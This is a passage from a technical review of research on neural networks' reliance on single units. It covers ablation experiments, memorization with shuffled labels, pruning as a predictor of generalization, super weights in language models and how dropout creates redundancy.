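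This network uses all its directions but doesn't depend on any particular one. Covering all the frequencies takes at most 49 units, so a layer of 500 has about ten units for each frequency. Doshi and colleagues argue that this redundancy makes generalizing solutions robust to the loss of units, and that overfitted solutions lack it. Their conclusion agrees with that of Morcos and colleagues, but for a different reason. The generalizing network is robust because many units do the same job, not because most of its units are idle.

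### Using a unit and needing it

The last step of the argument depends on how much disturbing a unit in use affects each answer. A memorizing network could spread each label across so many units that losing a few would hardly matter, in which case it would use every direction and still lose accuracy slowly as units are removed.

The effect is easiest to calculate in the last hidden layer. Suppose unit *i* contributes *cᵢ* to an image's margin over a particular wrong class, so that the whole margin *M* is the sum of these contributions. If an experimenter removes each unit with probability *f*, the new margin has the following mean and standard deviation:

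$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,M, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{f(1-f)\sum_i c_i^2}$$

Suppose two hypothetical networks each use 100 units and give an image a margin of 1. In network A, every unit contributes 0.01. Removing each unit with probability 0.5 leaves an average margin of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the answer almost never changes. In network B, 55 units contribute 0.1 each and the other 45 contribute −0.1 each. The same procedure leaves the same average margin, but the standard deviation is 0.5, so the answer changes about 16 percent of the time.

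Both networks use the same number of directions, but Network B is more fragile because its margin is what remains after large contributions mostly cancel. Adding independent noise to each unit has a similar effect, since it also shifts the margin by an amount that depends on a sum of squares. A network in which large contributions cancel would therefore do badly on both tests that Morcos and colleagues used.

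A memorizing network could plausibly resemble network B. All the images share the same weights. With true labels, many images of frogs push those weights in similar directions, and the contributions for each frog can add up. With shuffled labels, similar images often need different answers, so a weight that helps one image will harm another. This could explain the results on shuffled labels without assuming anything about how many directions a network uses. Testing this hypothesis would require measuring the individual contributions in both kinds of network.

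*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) measured a related conflict in networks trained with wrong labels on 10 percent of the images. It compared the average weight change that would help the network fit the mislabelled images with the one that would help it fit the rest. For most of the time the networks were memorizing the wrong labels, the two changes pointed in nearly opposite directions in every layer, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 (−1 means exactly opposite). Some of this opposition would occur whatever the labels were, because the total weight change approaches zero as training approaches a minimum, so its two parts must cancel.

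### How many units a memorized example needs

The effect of memorization is easier to isolate by comparing examples within a single network, because the weights, learning rate and training time are the same for all of them. Maini and colleagues did this with a nine-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the labels wrong. They counted how many feature maps they had to silence to change the network's answer on each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled training images.

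A gradient-based search chose the feature maps one at a time, each time picking the map that mattered most to the image in question and least to a random batch of other training images. To avoid finding tiny, accidental sensitivities, Maini and colleagues added noise to the image and averaged the network's output over five noisy copies. They counted the feature maps needed to change the network's answer for each image and averaged that count over more than 30 training runs. The average was 5.1 for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. More than 90 percent of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten.

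Memorized answers were easier to destroy, which supports the main finding of Morcos and colleagues. The result fits less well with their description-length argument, because each memorized answer depended on fewer units, not more. It is still compatible with that argument if different memorized images depend on different units. About 5,000 of the training images had wrong labels, and together they could involve a large part of the network even if each one depended on only a few feature maps.

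The search was targeted, however, so its counts do not predict the effect of removing feature maps at random. A random half of the feature maps would include a particular set of five only about 3 percent of the time. The low count also does not prove that the network stored a label in five places. The label might be spread over hundreds of feature maps, with a margin so narrow that losing the five largest contributions changes the answer.

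Maini and colleagues also found that after the search had changed an answer, accuracy on the other training images was 10 percent higher for mislabelled targets than for correctly labelled ones. They took this as a sign that the units behind memorized answers matter less for accuracy on the rest of the data. But the search had removed only about a third as many feature maps for the mislabelled targets, and removing fewer should do less damage.

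*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for a similar effect in correctly labelled images that are unusual for their class. In the Waterbirds dataset, most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so the minority groups are land birds on water and water birds on land. The researchers silenced up to three feature maps in a 50-layer residual network, choosing those with the largest weights or those to which a group's loss was most sensitive. Training accuracy shifted by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups and 2.15 points in the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups was relatively stable, which the researchers regard as evidence that the selected feature maps held memorized information.

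The network had not memorized these groups thoroughly, though. Its training accuracy was 47.83 percent for land birds on water and 69.64 percent for water birds on land, compared with more than 97 percent for both majority groups. If the network classifies a group correctly only about half the time, many of the group's images probably have narrow margins, and almost any disturbance would change some of the classifications. The result shows that performance on rare groups is sensitive to a few feature maps, but memorization is only one possible reason.

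### Whether memorization sits in particular layers

Morcos and colleagues ablated only the last three layers of their convolutional networks. If the networks stored memorized labels mainly in those layers, the experiment would have exaggerated how fragile memorizing networks are as a whole. This was plausible because Baldock and colleagues had concluded in 2021 that early layers generalize while later layers memorize.

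Maini and colleagues tested the idea by returning one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training and keeping the other layers' final weights. Returning the last layers to earlier weights had little effect on the network's answers for mislabelled images. In another experiment, they reset a single layer to its starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave almost all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

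The search for critical units also found feature maps scattered over many layers, in a similar pattern for mislabelled and correctly labelled images. These results make it less likely that the choice of layers caused the difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This problem doesn't affect the MNIST experiment, which removed units from every hidden layer.

The training method can also determine where a network stores memorized labels. Maini and colleagues used a method they called example-tied dropout. It kept some feature maps active for all images and assigned each training image a small subset of the others, which were active only when that image came up. After training, they switched off all the feature maps assigned to individual images. The table gives the accuracy before and after, including results for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

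| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

The networks stopped reproducing nearly all the wrong labels and did slightly better on new images. Many of the correctly labelled images they now got wrong were ambiguous or unusual, which suggests that the networks had memorized those as well. A network can therefore store memorized labels in units that the general rule does not depend on, though ordinary training does not necessarily separate the two this cleanly.

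### Separate or shared units

Modular arithmetic makes it possible to check whether a network separates the rule from the exceptions by itself, because researchers know what the weights for the rule should look like. Doshi and colleagues gave 35 percent of their training examples random answers. Without any added regularization, the network fitted these false answers and also scored nearly 100 percent on the test set. To tell the units apart, Doshi and colleagues measured how closely each unit's weights resembled a single wave. They broke a weight vector *u* into its component frequencies, written *ũ*, and calculated the inverse participation ratio:

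$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_j |\tilde{u}_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j |\tilde{u}_j|^2\right)^2}$$

The ratio is high when one frequency dominates and falls to 1/97 when all frequencies are equally strong. Each unit's score was the average of this ratio across its two sets of incoming weights and its outgoing weights.

The units formed a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. When Doshi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring units first, accuracy on the false answers fell steadily, while test accuracy and accuracy on the true training answers stayed high. When they removed the highest-scoring units first, test accuracy fell, but the network still reproduced the false answers. At this level of noise, the network stored the rule and the exceptions largely in different units. The steady fall also suggests that the false answers were spread over many of the low-scoring units.

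The separation is much less clean when more of the training answers are wrong. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 113, with up to 80 percent of the training answers wrong. Most of their networks used ReLU units, and the widest had 4,097 of them. Liu and Lu compared two ways of recovering the addition rule from a trained network.

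One method ranks the units and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. Liu and Lu ranked them by inverse participation ratio, or by a measure of the largest effect a unit could have on the output. The other method, frequency filtering, keeps every unit but changes its weights. It finds the strongest frequency in a unit's outgoing weights and removes all other frequencies from both the incoming and outgoing weights.

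Selecting units improved test accuracy, especially when few answers were wrong, but filtering frequencies improved it far more. Even with 80 percent of the answers wrong, the filtered networks reached nearly perfect test accuracy. A network built from only the deleted frequencies mostly reproduced the wrong answers. The full network had therefore learned the rule, but its memorized answers overrode it.

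Filtering relies on knowing that waves solve this particular task, an advantage that selection lacks, so its success alone does not prove that the rule is spread across the whole layer. But when Liu and Lu selected the best units and then filtered them, the result was substantially worse than when they filtered the full network, so the discarded units must have contained useful parts of the rule. However, the two filtered parts do not add up exactly to the original network, because the units are nonlinear.

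These results show that a network trained on many false labels can both memorize and find structure, which complicates the description-length argument because that argument relies on a contrast between the two. If each unit encodes part of the rule and some of the memorized labels, ablating it damages both, and the ablation curve doesn't separate the accuracy lost from each. Measuring accuracy separately for true and false labels, as Doshi and colleagues did, would make the curves for partly shuffled data easier to interpret.

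### Memory built on the general rule

The overlap can go further than shared units. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that small language models used parts of their reasoning to reproduce memorized wrong answers. They trained one model to add four-digit numbers and another to answer questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In the main experiments, 5 percent of the training answers were wrong.

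The addition model learned the rule first. After about 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct sum for nearly all the examples with false answers, even though it had never seen those correct sums. It began to memorize the false answers only after about 5,000 steps. When Du and colleagues converted the activity at intermediate layers directly into an answer, one layer still gave the correct first digit for about half of the memorized examples, but by the next layer the false digit had replaced it.

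To answer a two-fact question, the model must first identify an intermediate person, here Adam's mentor. It can memorize a false answer without this step, because the question alone identifies the answer. But when Du and colleagues erased the directions that encoded the intermediate person's identity, the model also became substantially worse at reproducing memorized answers. This experiment removed linear combinations of units instead of individual units, so it tested single directions in the broader sense.

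Individual units in the addition model changed only slightly when the model memorized false answers. One unit was strongly active for sums in certain ranges both before and after memorization, but its activation for 3536 + 4028, which had the false answer 6108, fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When Du and colleagues restored the activations from before memorization throughout the higher layers, the model lost much of its ability to reproduce false answers but could still add. The memorized answers therefore depended on small changes to the activity that performed addition.

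In the two-fact task, disabling any of the important attention heads sharply reduced performance on new questions, which require the rule, but had a milder effect on memorized answers. In the addition task, one pair of heads mattered more for addition and another mattered more for memorized answers. Du and colleagues conclude that the model spreads each memorized answer over several parts of the input and several intermediate results, so some of the information survives when one part is missing.

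This is close to the thinly spread memory that the description-length argument leaves out, and the order of fragility in the two-fact task is the reverse of what Morcos and colleagues found. However, the experiments differ in important ways. Du and colleagues selected heads for their importance, while Morcos and colleagues removed units at random. The language models also had a rule that worked for 95 percent of their training answers, and they could build on it to learn the exceptions. A network trained on fully shuffled labels has no such rule.

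## Whether low reliance predicts good generalization

Training on shuffled labels makes a network rely more on single directions. This does not imply that a network that relies less on them will generalize better, because memorization may be only one cause of high reliance. If the optimizer or layer width also affects reliance, a network could depend on a few units without having memorized anything.

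The converse claim, that low reliance goes with good generalization, can be read as a prediction or as advice. As a prediction, it means that trained networks with a higher ablation AUC tend to do better on new data. As advice, it means that making a network rely less on single directions will improve it. The prediction could be right and the advice wrong if something else, such as a good learning rate, both lowers reliance and improves generalization.

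### Ablation AUC as a substitute for held-out data

Practitioners usually hold out some labelled examples as a validation set to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Ablation AUC needs only training examples, so Morcos and colleagues suggested using it instead of a validation set when labelled examples are scarce. They tried it for both decisions.

To test early stopping, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units on MNIST and measured its ablation AUC throughout training. The AUC began to drop when the test loss and training loss began to diverge, which is when a practitioner would want to stop. They also report a Spearman correlation of −0.728 between AUC and test loss during training. (Spearman's correlation compares ranks, so −1 would mean that a higher AUC always went with a lower test loss.) In the main text they present this correlation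 as part of the MNIST experiment, but in the plot's caption they attribute it to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

A correlation over one training run is weak evidence that the AUC can detect overfitting. An untrained network classifies about 10 percent of its training images correctly even with no units ablated, so its ablation curve is flat at 0.1 and its AUC is as low as it can be. Its test loss is also high. As the network learns, the AUC rises and the test loss falls, which produces a negative correlation even if the AUC contains no information about overfitting. The drop in AUC late in training is stronger evidence, because by then the network fits its training images well, but one network doesn't establish how reliably the drop marks the right time to stop training.

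To test AUC as a way to choose settings, Morcos and colleagues trained 192 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, two at each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The Spearman correlation between AUC and test accuracy was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random and picked the one with the highest AUC. The last column of the table shows the expected result of picking one of the 48 settings at random.

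| The chosen setting was | Choice by ablation AUC | Blind choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best of the 48 | 13% | 2% |
| Among the best five | 83% | 10% |
| Among the best ten | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen model's test accuracy was 1 percentage point below that of the best available model, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. For comparison, an accuracy estimate from 1,000 validation images would have a standard error of about 1.3 points for a model that is right 80 percent of the time.

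Choosing by AUC worked in this search, but it may have done so largely by identifying networks that had failed to train. Some learning rates are too low or too high for a network to fit even its training images within 100 passes. Such a network has low training accuracy, and therefore a low AUC, as well as low test accuracy. Separating these networks from the successful ones would produce much of a high correlation between AUC and test accuracy, and training accuracy alone could separate them. Morcos and colleagues do not report training accuracy as a baseline. They describe both experiments as proofs of principle on simple datasets.

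### Robustness to pruning across 324 networks

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a broader test of a closely related measure, with baselines. They removed individual weights instead of whole units. Their measure, prunability, is the smallest fraction of its weights that a network can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10 percent:

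$$\mu = \min\{\kappa : L(w_\kappa) \le 1.1\, L(w)\}$$

Here *L*(*w*) is the training loss of the intact network and *L*(*w_κ*) is the loss after setting all but a fraction *κ* of the weights to zero, with no retraining. A low value means the network tolerates the removal of many weights. Kuhn and colleagues removed either the smallest weights or randomly chosen ones.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect a link. For a network that loses each weight at random with probability α, an existing result of McAllester's limits the expected gap between test error and training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

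$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \ln\frac{m}{\delta} + \ln c}{2(m-1)}}$$

where *m* is the number of training examples, ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights and *c* is the number of values of α that the experimenter tried. With 50,000 examples and a squared norm of 10,000, the limit is about 0.16 if the network tolerates losing half its weights and about 0.07 if it tolerates losing 90 percent. With a squared norm of 1,000,000, however, the first figure becomes 1.6, which is no limit at all because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that many large networks are in this position. The bound also concerns the thinned network and not the intact one that people would actually use, so it is motivation more than explanation.

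The test covered 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization. They differed in width, depth, dropout rate, weight decay and data augmentation. Kuhn and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A τ of 0.65 means that about 82 percent of pairs are ranked correctly. They also calculated τ for networks that differed in only one setting.

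| Measure | All networks | Only width differs | Only dropout differs | Only augmentation differs | Only weight decay differs | Only depth differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, smallest weights | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Pruning, random weights | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Noise in the weights | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Margins on training images | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
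| Training loss | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.11 |

The first column supports the prediction. Training loss was useless, so the dull explanation for the 2018 result doesn't apply to these networks.

The other columns show that nearly all of this predictive power came from differences in dropout rate. Dropout trains a network to cope with missing parts and also improves generalization, so robustness to pruning and generalization would be correlated even if neither affected the other. When only weight decay or augmentation differed, robustness to pruning predicted generalization no better than chance. No other measure did well in those cases either, perhaps because these settings changed generalization so little that random differences between training runs determined which networks generalized better.

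Margins predicted generalization best, although that measure had the advantage of a regression fitted to a set of trained networks. Wide margins make a network tolerant of any disturbance, so robustness to pruning might predict generalization only because it measures margins indirectly. Kuhn and colleagues calculated how much information one measure's ranking of the networks gives about another's once the settings are known, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Robustness to pruning scored 0.045 with robustness to weight noise but only 0.012 with margins, so margins are probably not the whole explanation. It scored 0.032 with generalization, compared with 0.176 for margins. Kuhn and colleagues took this to suggest that robustness to pruning is less likely to have a direct causal link to generalization, which matters more for the advice than for the prediction.

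In a harder test, they varied the width of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. As width grew, the test loss fell, rose and fell again. Prunability correlated moderately with test loss (τ = 0.36), more than any other measure did, but only weakly with the share of test images the networks misclassified (τ = 0.13).

Kuhn and colleagues took their method from a 2020 study in which Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 generalization measures, and they tested some of the measures that did best in that study. None of the twelve measures in their main comparison involves silencing units, so their results are indirect evidence about ablation AUC. The closest test to that is random pruning, which did slightly worse than removing the smallest weights.

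### Pruning that damages a network during training

A network that is more fragile at some point in training can end up generalizing better. In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) removed whole convolutional filters, and therefore whole units, at intervals during training. They defined the instability of each removal as the fraction of test accuracy lost immediately afterwards. For example, a fall from 80 to 60 percent is an instability of 0.25.

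The more damage the removals did, the better the finished network generalized. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between stability and final test accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. Removing the filters with the largest weights did more immediate damage than removing those with the smallest, but it led to higher final accuracy. All these networks reached 100 percent training accuracy, so the differences in test accuracy were due to generalization. When pruning was already very destructive, however, making it more so lowered final accuracy.

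Bartoldson and colleagues found that zeroing the filters for only 50 training steps, then letting them train again, raised final accuracy about as much as pruning them permanently, so the gain did not come from having fewer weights. Adding random noise to the weights also helped if it lasted long enough. Less stable pruning also produced networks at flatter minima. They argue that pruning and noise help because the remaining units have to learn to work while others are missing or corrupted.

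This result is compatible with the 2018 prediction, which concerns random ablation of finished networks. The instability of a pruning step depends on which filters the experimenter picks, and the network then has many more training steps to recover. But the result is a reason for caution about the advice, because trying to keep the damage from every removal small throughout training would have produced networks that generalized worse, within the range tested.

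### Spreading a computation over more units

The advice needs an experiment that lowers reliance and leaves everything else alone. Sager and colleagues came close to one with their networks for addition modulo 31. The measure they set out to change was how evenly a layer's *n* units share the outgoing weights. If *aⱼ* is the length of the vector of weights leaving unit *j*, the participation ratio is

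$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{n\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Four units with lengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a ratio of 0.5, and four equal units have a ratio of 1. Multiplying the ratio by *n* gives an effective number of units, which is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

Standard training left the first hidden layer with about 154 effective units out of 256, and about 84 units had almost no outgoing weight. Each weight's update combined the gradient, which gives the change that would reduce the error, with weight decay, which pulls the weight towards zero. The networks used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the sum of these two terms. A unit with a weak gradient therefore still gets steps of normal size, but they consist mostly of decay, so its weights shrink towards zero.

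Sager and colleagues intervened on the gradient *gⱼ* of each unit's incoming weights before it reached Adam. They kept its direction and moved its length towards the layer's average length *ḡ*:

$$\tilde g_j = \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert}\Big((1-\beta)\lVert g_j\rVert + \beta\,\bar g\Big)$$

Nothing changes with β = 0, while with β = 1, three units whose gradients have lengths 1, 2 and 6 all get a gradient of length 3. Full equalization raised the effective number of units from 154 to 254. Both kinds of network solved the problem with the same wave-based method, and their training loss, average margin and overall weight size differed by only a few percent. Margins, which complicate the comparison between shuffled and true labels, therefore cannot explain the results that follow.

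In the removal tests described earlier, the equalized networks relied less on their units, whether the units were removed at random (an area of 0.770 against 0.674), starting with those with the largest outgoing weights, or starting with the most damaging. Yet they did slightly worse on the additions held back from training, with a test accuracy of 0.976 against 0.998, when they should have done better if lower reliance improved generalization.

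Other versions of the training procedure point the same way. The table gives averages over three or five training runs.

| Training procedure | Test accuracy | Area under random-removal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.995 | 0.675 |
| Gradients equalized | 0.976 | 0.776 |
| Only the decay rescaled, unit by unit | 0.979 | 0.782 |
| Gradient and decay rescaled together | 0.996 | 0.664 |
| Unequal gradient lengths assigned to units at random | 0.980 | 0.607 |
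| Incoming weights held at a fixed length | 0.954 | 0.607 |
| Nero, an optimizer that scales each unit's steps separately | 0.985 | 0.748 |

Three of these procedures produced test accuracies between 0.976 and 0.980, yet their areas range from 0.607 to 0.782. The two most accurate kinds of network rank in the middle for robustness. Choosing a network by its area would have given one about 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the best. The third and fourth rows also confirm that a unit stays in use when its gradient is large relative to its decay, whether the experimenter changes the gradient or the decay.

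The drop in test accuracy from 0.998 to 0.976 is weak evidence that spreading the computation over more units harms generalization. There are only 961 pairs of numbers to add, and the researchers held back 40 percent of them, so the difference amounts to about eight additions. It also disappears in wider networks. With 2,048 units in the layer, both kinds of network reached 0.998, although one had 332 effective units and the other 2,046. At β = 0.25, test accuracy was practically unchanged at 0.997, but a greedy search had to remove 43 units instead of 23 to push accuracy below one half. And when the researchers switched on equalization after a standard network had learned to generalize, its participation ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.99 while its test accuracy stayed at 0.997. So spreading the computation probably doesn't harm generalization as such, and it is more certain that a large change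 in reliance brought no improvement.

The experiment is limited because standard training was already almost perfect, which left little room for improvement. Lower reliance might still help a network that gets one test image in five wrong. But the experiment does rule out lower reliance by itself as a sign of better generalization, since the lower reliance here came from the balance between gradient and decay.

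The concentration developed while the networks were learning to generalize. In five standard runs, the participation ratio was at least 0.997 when the network had just fitted its training examples but still failed on new ones. By the time test accuracy reached 0.95, more than a thousand passes later, the ratio had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67, and it hardly changed afterwards. This drop fits the description-length argument, in which a memorizing network uses every unit and a generalizing one uses fewer, but the high early value may mean only that training had not yet changed the balance between units. Random starting weights would have nearly the same ratio. If each unit has 256 outgoing weights drawn from a normal distribution, the length of its weight vector varies by about 4 percent from unit to unit, which gives a ratio of 0.998.

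It also doesn't follow that the memorizing stage was more robust to ablation, because equal outgoing weights do not prevent large contributions from cancelling.

Generalization can also mean adapting to a related task, and the less reliant networks were clearly worse at this. After learning addition, the standard networks needed 640 further passes to reach 90 percent test accuracy on subtraction, while the equalized ones needed 1,540 and a new network needed 1,410. The nearly unused units accounted for about two thirds of the difference, since the standard networks could use them for subtraction without disturbing what the other units had learned. The standard networks had this advantage only on tasks that needed new combinations of the same waves. On multiplication, both kinds of network were slower than a new one.

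### Large models that fail after losing a few units

Some large language models perform well on a wide range of text and images but stop working after losing a handful of units. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models with about 7 billion parameters that answer questions about pictures. They ranked each model's units by how strongly the units responded to photographs of ten kinds of object and, in one model, also by how sensitive the loss was to each unit. They then silenced the units in order, starting with the highest ranked.

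They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity jumped at least tenfold in one step and its descriptions matched the pictures no better than random text would. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point.

Lu and colleagues silenced four units in LLaVA-1.5, and the model stopped writing anything meaningful, even in reply to plain text. The four units were the same for all ten kinds of object, with two near the start of the language part of the model and two near its end. For pictures of cars, silencing them raised perplexity from 2.26 to about 15,300. In the visual parts of the model, the researchers had to silence thousands of units before the descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and the language stayed fluent.

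The other model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after losing between 1,000 and 14,400 units at the same position, depending on the object. Part of the difference between the models may come from the ranking rather than from robustness, because Lu and colleagues ranked InstructBLIP's units by response and sensitivity combined, and LLaVA's by response alone. They also note that their search doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, so InstructBLIP could have a small critical set that the ranking missed.

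A single weight can be just as important. Yu and colleagues found individual weights, which they called super weights, whose removal ruins a language model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated their experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Setting the published weights to zero multiplied perplexity by 3,663 in OLMo-1B, which has about 1.3 billion parameters, and by about 4,400 in the larger OLMo-7B. It also ruined three other models. Subramanian and colleagues had no published list for five further models, so they removed the weights with the largest values, which had no measurable effect. These models may have no super weights, or size alone may be the wrong way to find them.

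The apparent damage depended on the task used to measure it. On science questions with four answer options, OLMo-1B's accuracy fell from 61 to 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. OLMo-7B's accuracy fell only from 73 to 61 percent, even though its perplexity had risen more. A model that can no longer write may still rank four given answers fairly well.

It is also unclear how much information about the input these critical parts carry. Yu and colleagues found the super weights by tracing a few extremely large activations back to their source. According to Subramanian and colleagues, other researchers had already shown that these activations stay the same whatever the input. A constant activation carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero still gives the later layers a value they have never received, which is the kind of damage that Li and Janson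 call spoofing. Sager and colleagues saw this on a small scale. In one variant of their addition networks, 20 to 50 units became active on every input, and silencing them had a large effect on the outputs. Replacing these units' activations with their averages changed test accuracy by at most 0.003. If the critical units in large models behave the same way, clamping them to their averages would do much less harm than silencing them, and the collapse would not show that the models store essential information in a few places.

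Even if taken at face value, the collapses came from removing targeted units, while Morcos and colleagues removed units in random order. Lu and colleagues found that silencing the same number of randomly chosen units had a negligible effect. But LLaVA has 131,072 units at the position in question, so four random units would include at least one of the critical four only about once in 8,000 draws. The control therefore shows that the critical units are unusually important, but it doesn't show that the model would survive randomly losing a tenth or half of its units.

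Cumulative random removal does not necessarily hide a critical unit, either. Suppose that a ten-class network drops to chance as soon as it loses one particular unit, and that no other unit matters at all. In a random order, that unit is equally likely to go at any point, so with a fraction *f* removed the average accuracy is 1 − 0.9*f*, and the ablation AUC is only 0.55. With four critical units, the result depends on how they work together:

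$$\text{any one loss is fatal: } \int_0^1 \big(0.1 + 0.9(1-f)^4\big)\,df = 0.28$$

$$\text{only losing all four is fatal: } \int_0^1 \big(1 - 0.9f^4\big)\,df = 0.82$$

LLaVA seems closer to the second case. When Lu and colleagues silenced five units at another position, one after another, the descriptions got steadily worse over the first four, but perplexity barely changed until the fifth. Such a model could have a high AUC under random removal and still fail when a few well-chosen units are silenced.

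The 2018 finding is about networks of the same design that differ in how much they memorized, so the collapses do not contradict it. There is no version of these language models that memorized more to compare them with, and a version trained on scrambled text might be even more fragile. The collapses do rule out the stronger claim that a network that generalizes well can lose any small set of its units without failing.

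## Dropout and redundant copies

Dropout switches off random units during training, which should discourage a network from relying on any particular unit. Morcos and colleagues argued that it protects a memorizing network against the loss of units only up to the fraction dropped in training, and their experiment on MNIST supported this. Later work has found that wide networks develop redundancy without dropout, and that dropout can protect against losses beyond that fraction in a network that generalizes.

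### Co-adaptation

Srivastava and colleagues attributed the benefit of dropout to reducing co-adaptation between units. In ordinary training, each weight adjusts to what all the other units are doing at that moment, so one unit can come to correct another's mistakes. The pair may fit the training images very well, but on a new image the correction may no longer match the mistake. With dropout, either unit is often missing during training, and a unit that only corrects another increases the error whenever the other is off.

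"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" compares groups of units that depend on each other to conspiracies. Ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot of fifty. Suppose each person independently does their part with probability 0.9. A plot that needs all fifty people succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time. A plot that needs five succeeds 59 percent of the time, and at least one of ten such plots almost always succeeds.

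Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on MNIST, each with 256 hidden units. Without dropout, no unit seemed to detect anything meaningful by itself. With half the units dropped at each training step, the units detected edges, strokes and spots. Both networks reproduced test images about equally well. The researchers judged what each unit detects from pictures of its weights, which don't show how much the network relies on that unit.

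*Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) describes a slightly different effect, in which dropout produces something close to copies of a unit. In its example, one unit of a digit classifier specializes in vertical lines, such as those in the digit 1. Dropout sometimes turns that unit off, so other units have to learn to detect vertical lines too, and no single unit is indispensable.

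Srivastava and colleagues had considered whether units would copy one another, but expected the units in a layer to keep doing different things. They compared copying to replica codes, which protect a message on a noisy line by sending it several times. Other codes protect a message better. For example, suppose four units have to carry two numbers, *a* and *b*. If the units hold *a*, *a*, *b* and *b*, losing two at random destroys one of the numbers a third of the time. If they hold *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, any two surviving units determine both numbers.

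This comparison may understate the value of copying, though. Recovering *a* and *b* from the second code takes a different calculation for each pair of surviving units, but the next layer of a network applies the same weights whichever units are missing. With copies, the next layer only has to add them up.

### The copying argument

Morcos and colleagues considered whether a memorizing network with enough capacity could copy the information in one direction to several others, a possibility that Srivastava and colleagues had dismissed. Training would favour only as many copies as are needed to withstand the dropout fraction in use. The trained network should then tolerate losing that fraction of its units but remain highly reliant on single directions when more are removed.

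The argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a network needs *N* items of information to classify an image, each item has *k* copies in separate units, and an experimenter removes each unit independently with probability *f*. The chance of losing all the copies of an item is *f* to the power *k*, so the probability of losing at least one item is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f^k)^N$$

With three copies and *f* = 0.3, the network loses any given item 2.7 percent of the time, but it loses at least one of 20 items 42 percent of the time. At *f* = 0.6, these figures rise to 21.6 percent and 99 percent.

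| Fraction of units removed | One copy of each of 20 items | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | over 99% | 42% | 5% |
| 0.6 | over 99% | 99% | 80% |

A network needs three copies to keep the risk at or below 5 percent at a dropout fraction of 0.1, four at 0.2 and five at 0.3. If the argument is right, a memorizing network trained with more dropout should tolerate more ablation before its performance drops.

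Dropout would favour the same number of copies in a network that had learned a rule as in one that had memorized its training data. The two kinds of network differ only if they need different numbers of items. With three copies of each item, the risk at *f* = 0.6 is 39 percent for two items, instead of 99 percent. The copying argument therefore depends on the description-length argument that a memorizing network has more to represent.

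The model also simplifies in ways that affect the shape of the curve. A real network loses an item gradually. Losing one of three copies weakens the signal to the next layer by a third, which can change an answer with a narrow margin, while an answer with a wide margin may stay the same even when all three copies are lost. Different images also depend on different items, so losing one item lowers accuracy on only some images.

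In this model, training need not stop adding copies once the network can tolerate losing exactly the dropout fraction of its units. With five copies of each item and dropout of 0.3, the network still lacks at least one item in 5 percent of training steps, and a sixth copy would cut this to 1.4 percent. Each further copy helps less, and the number at which training settles depends on what else the units could be used for. Protection should therefore fade gradually past the dropout fraction.

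### Ablation beyond the dropout fraction

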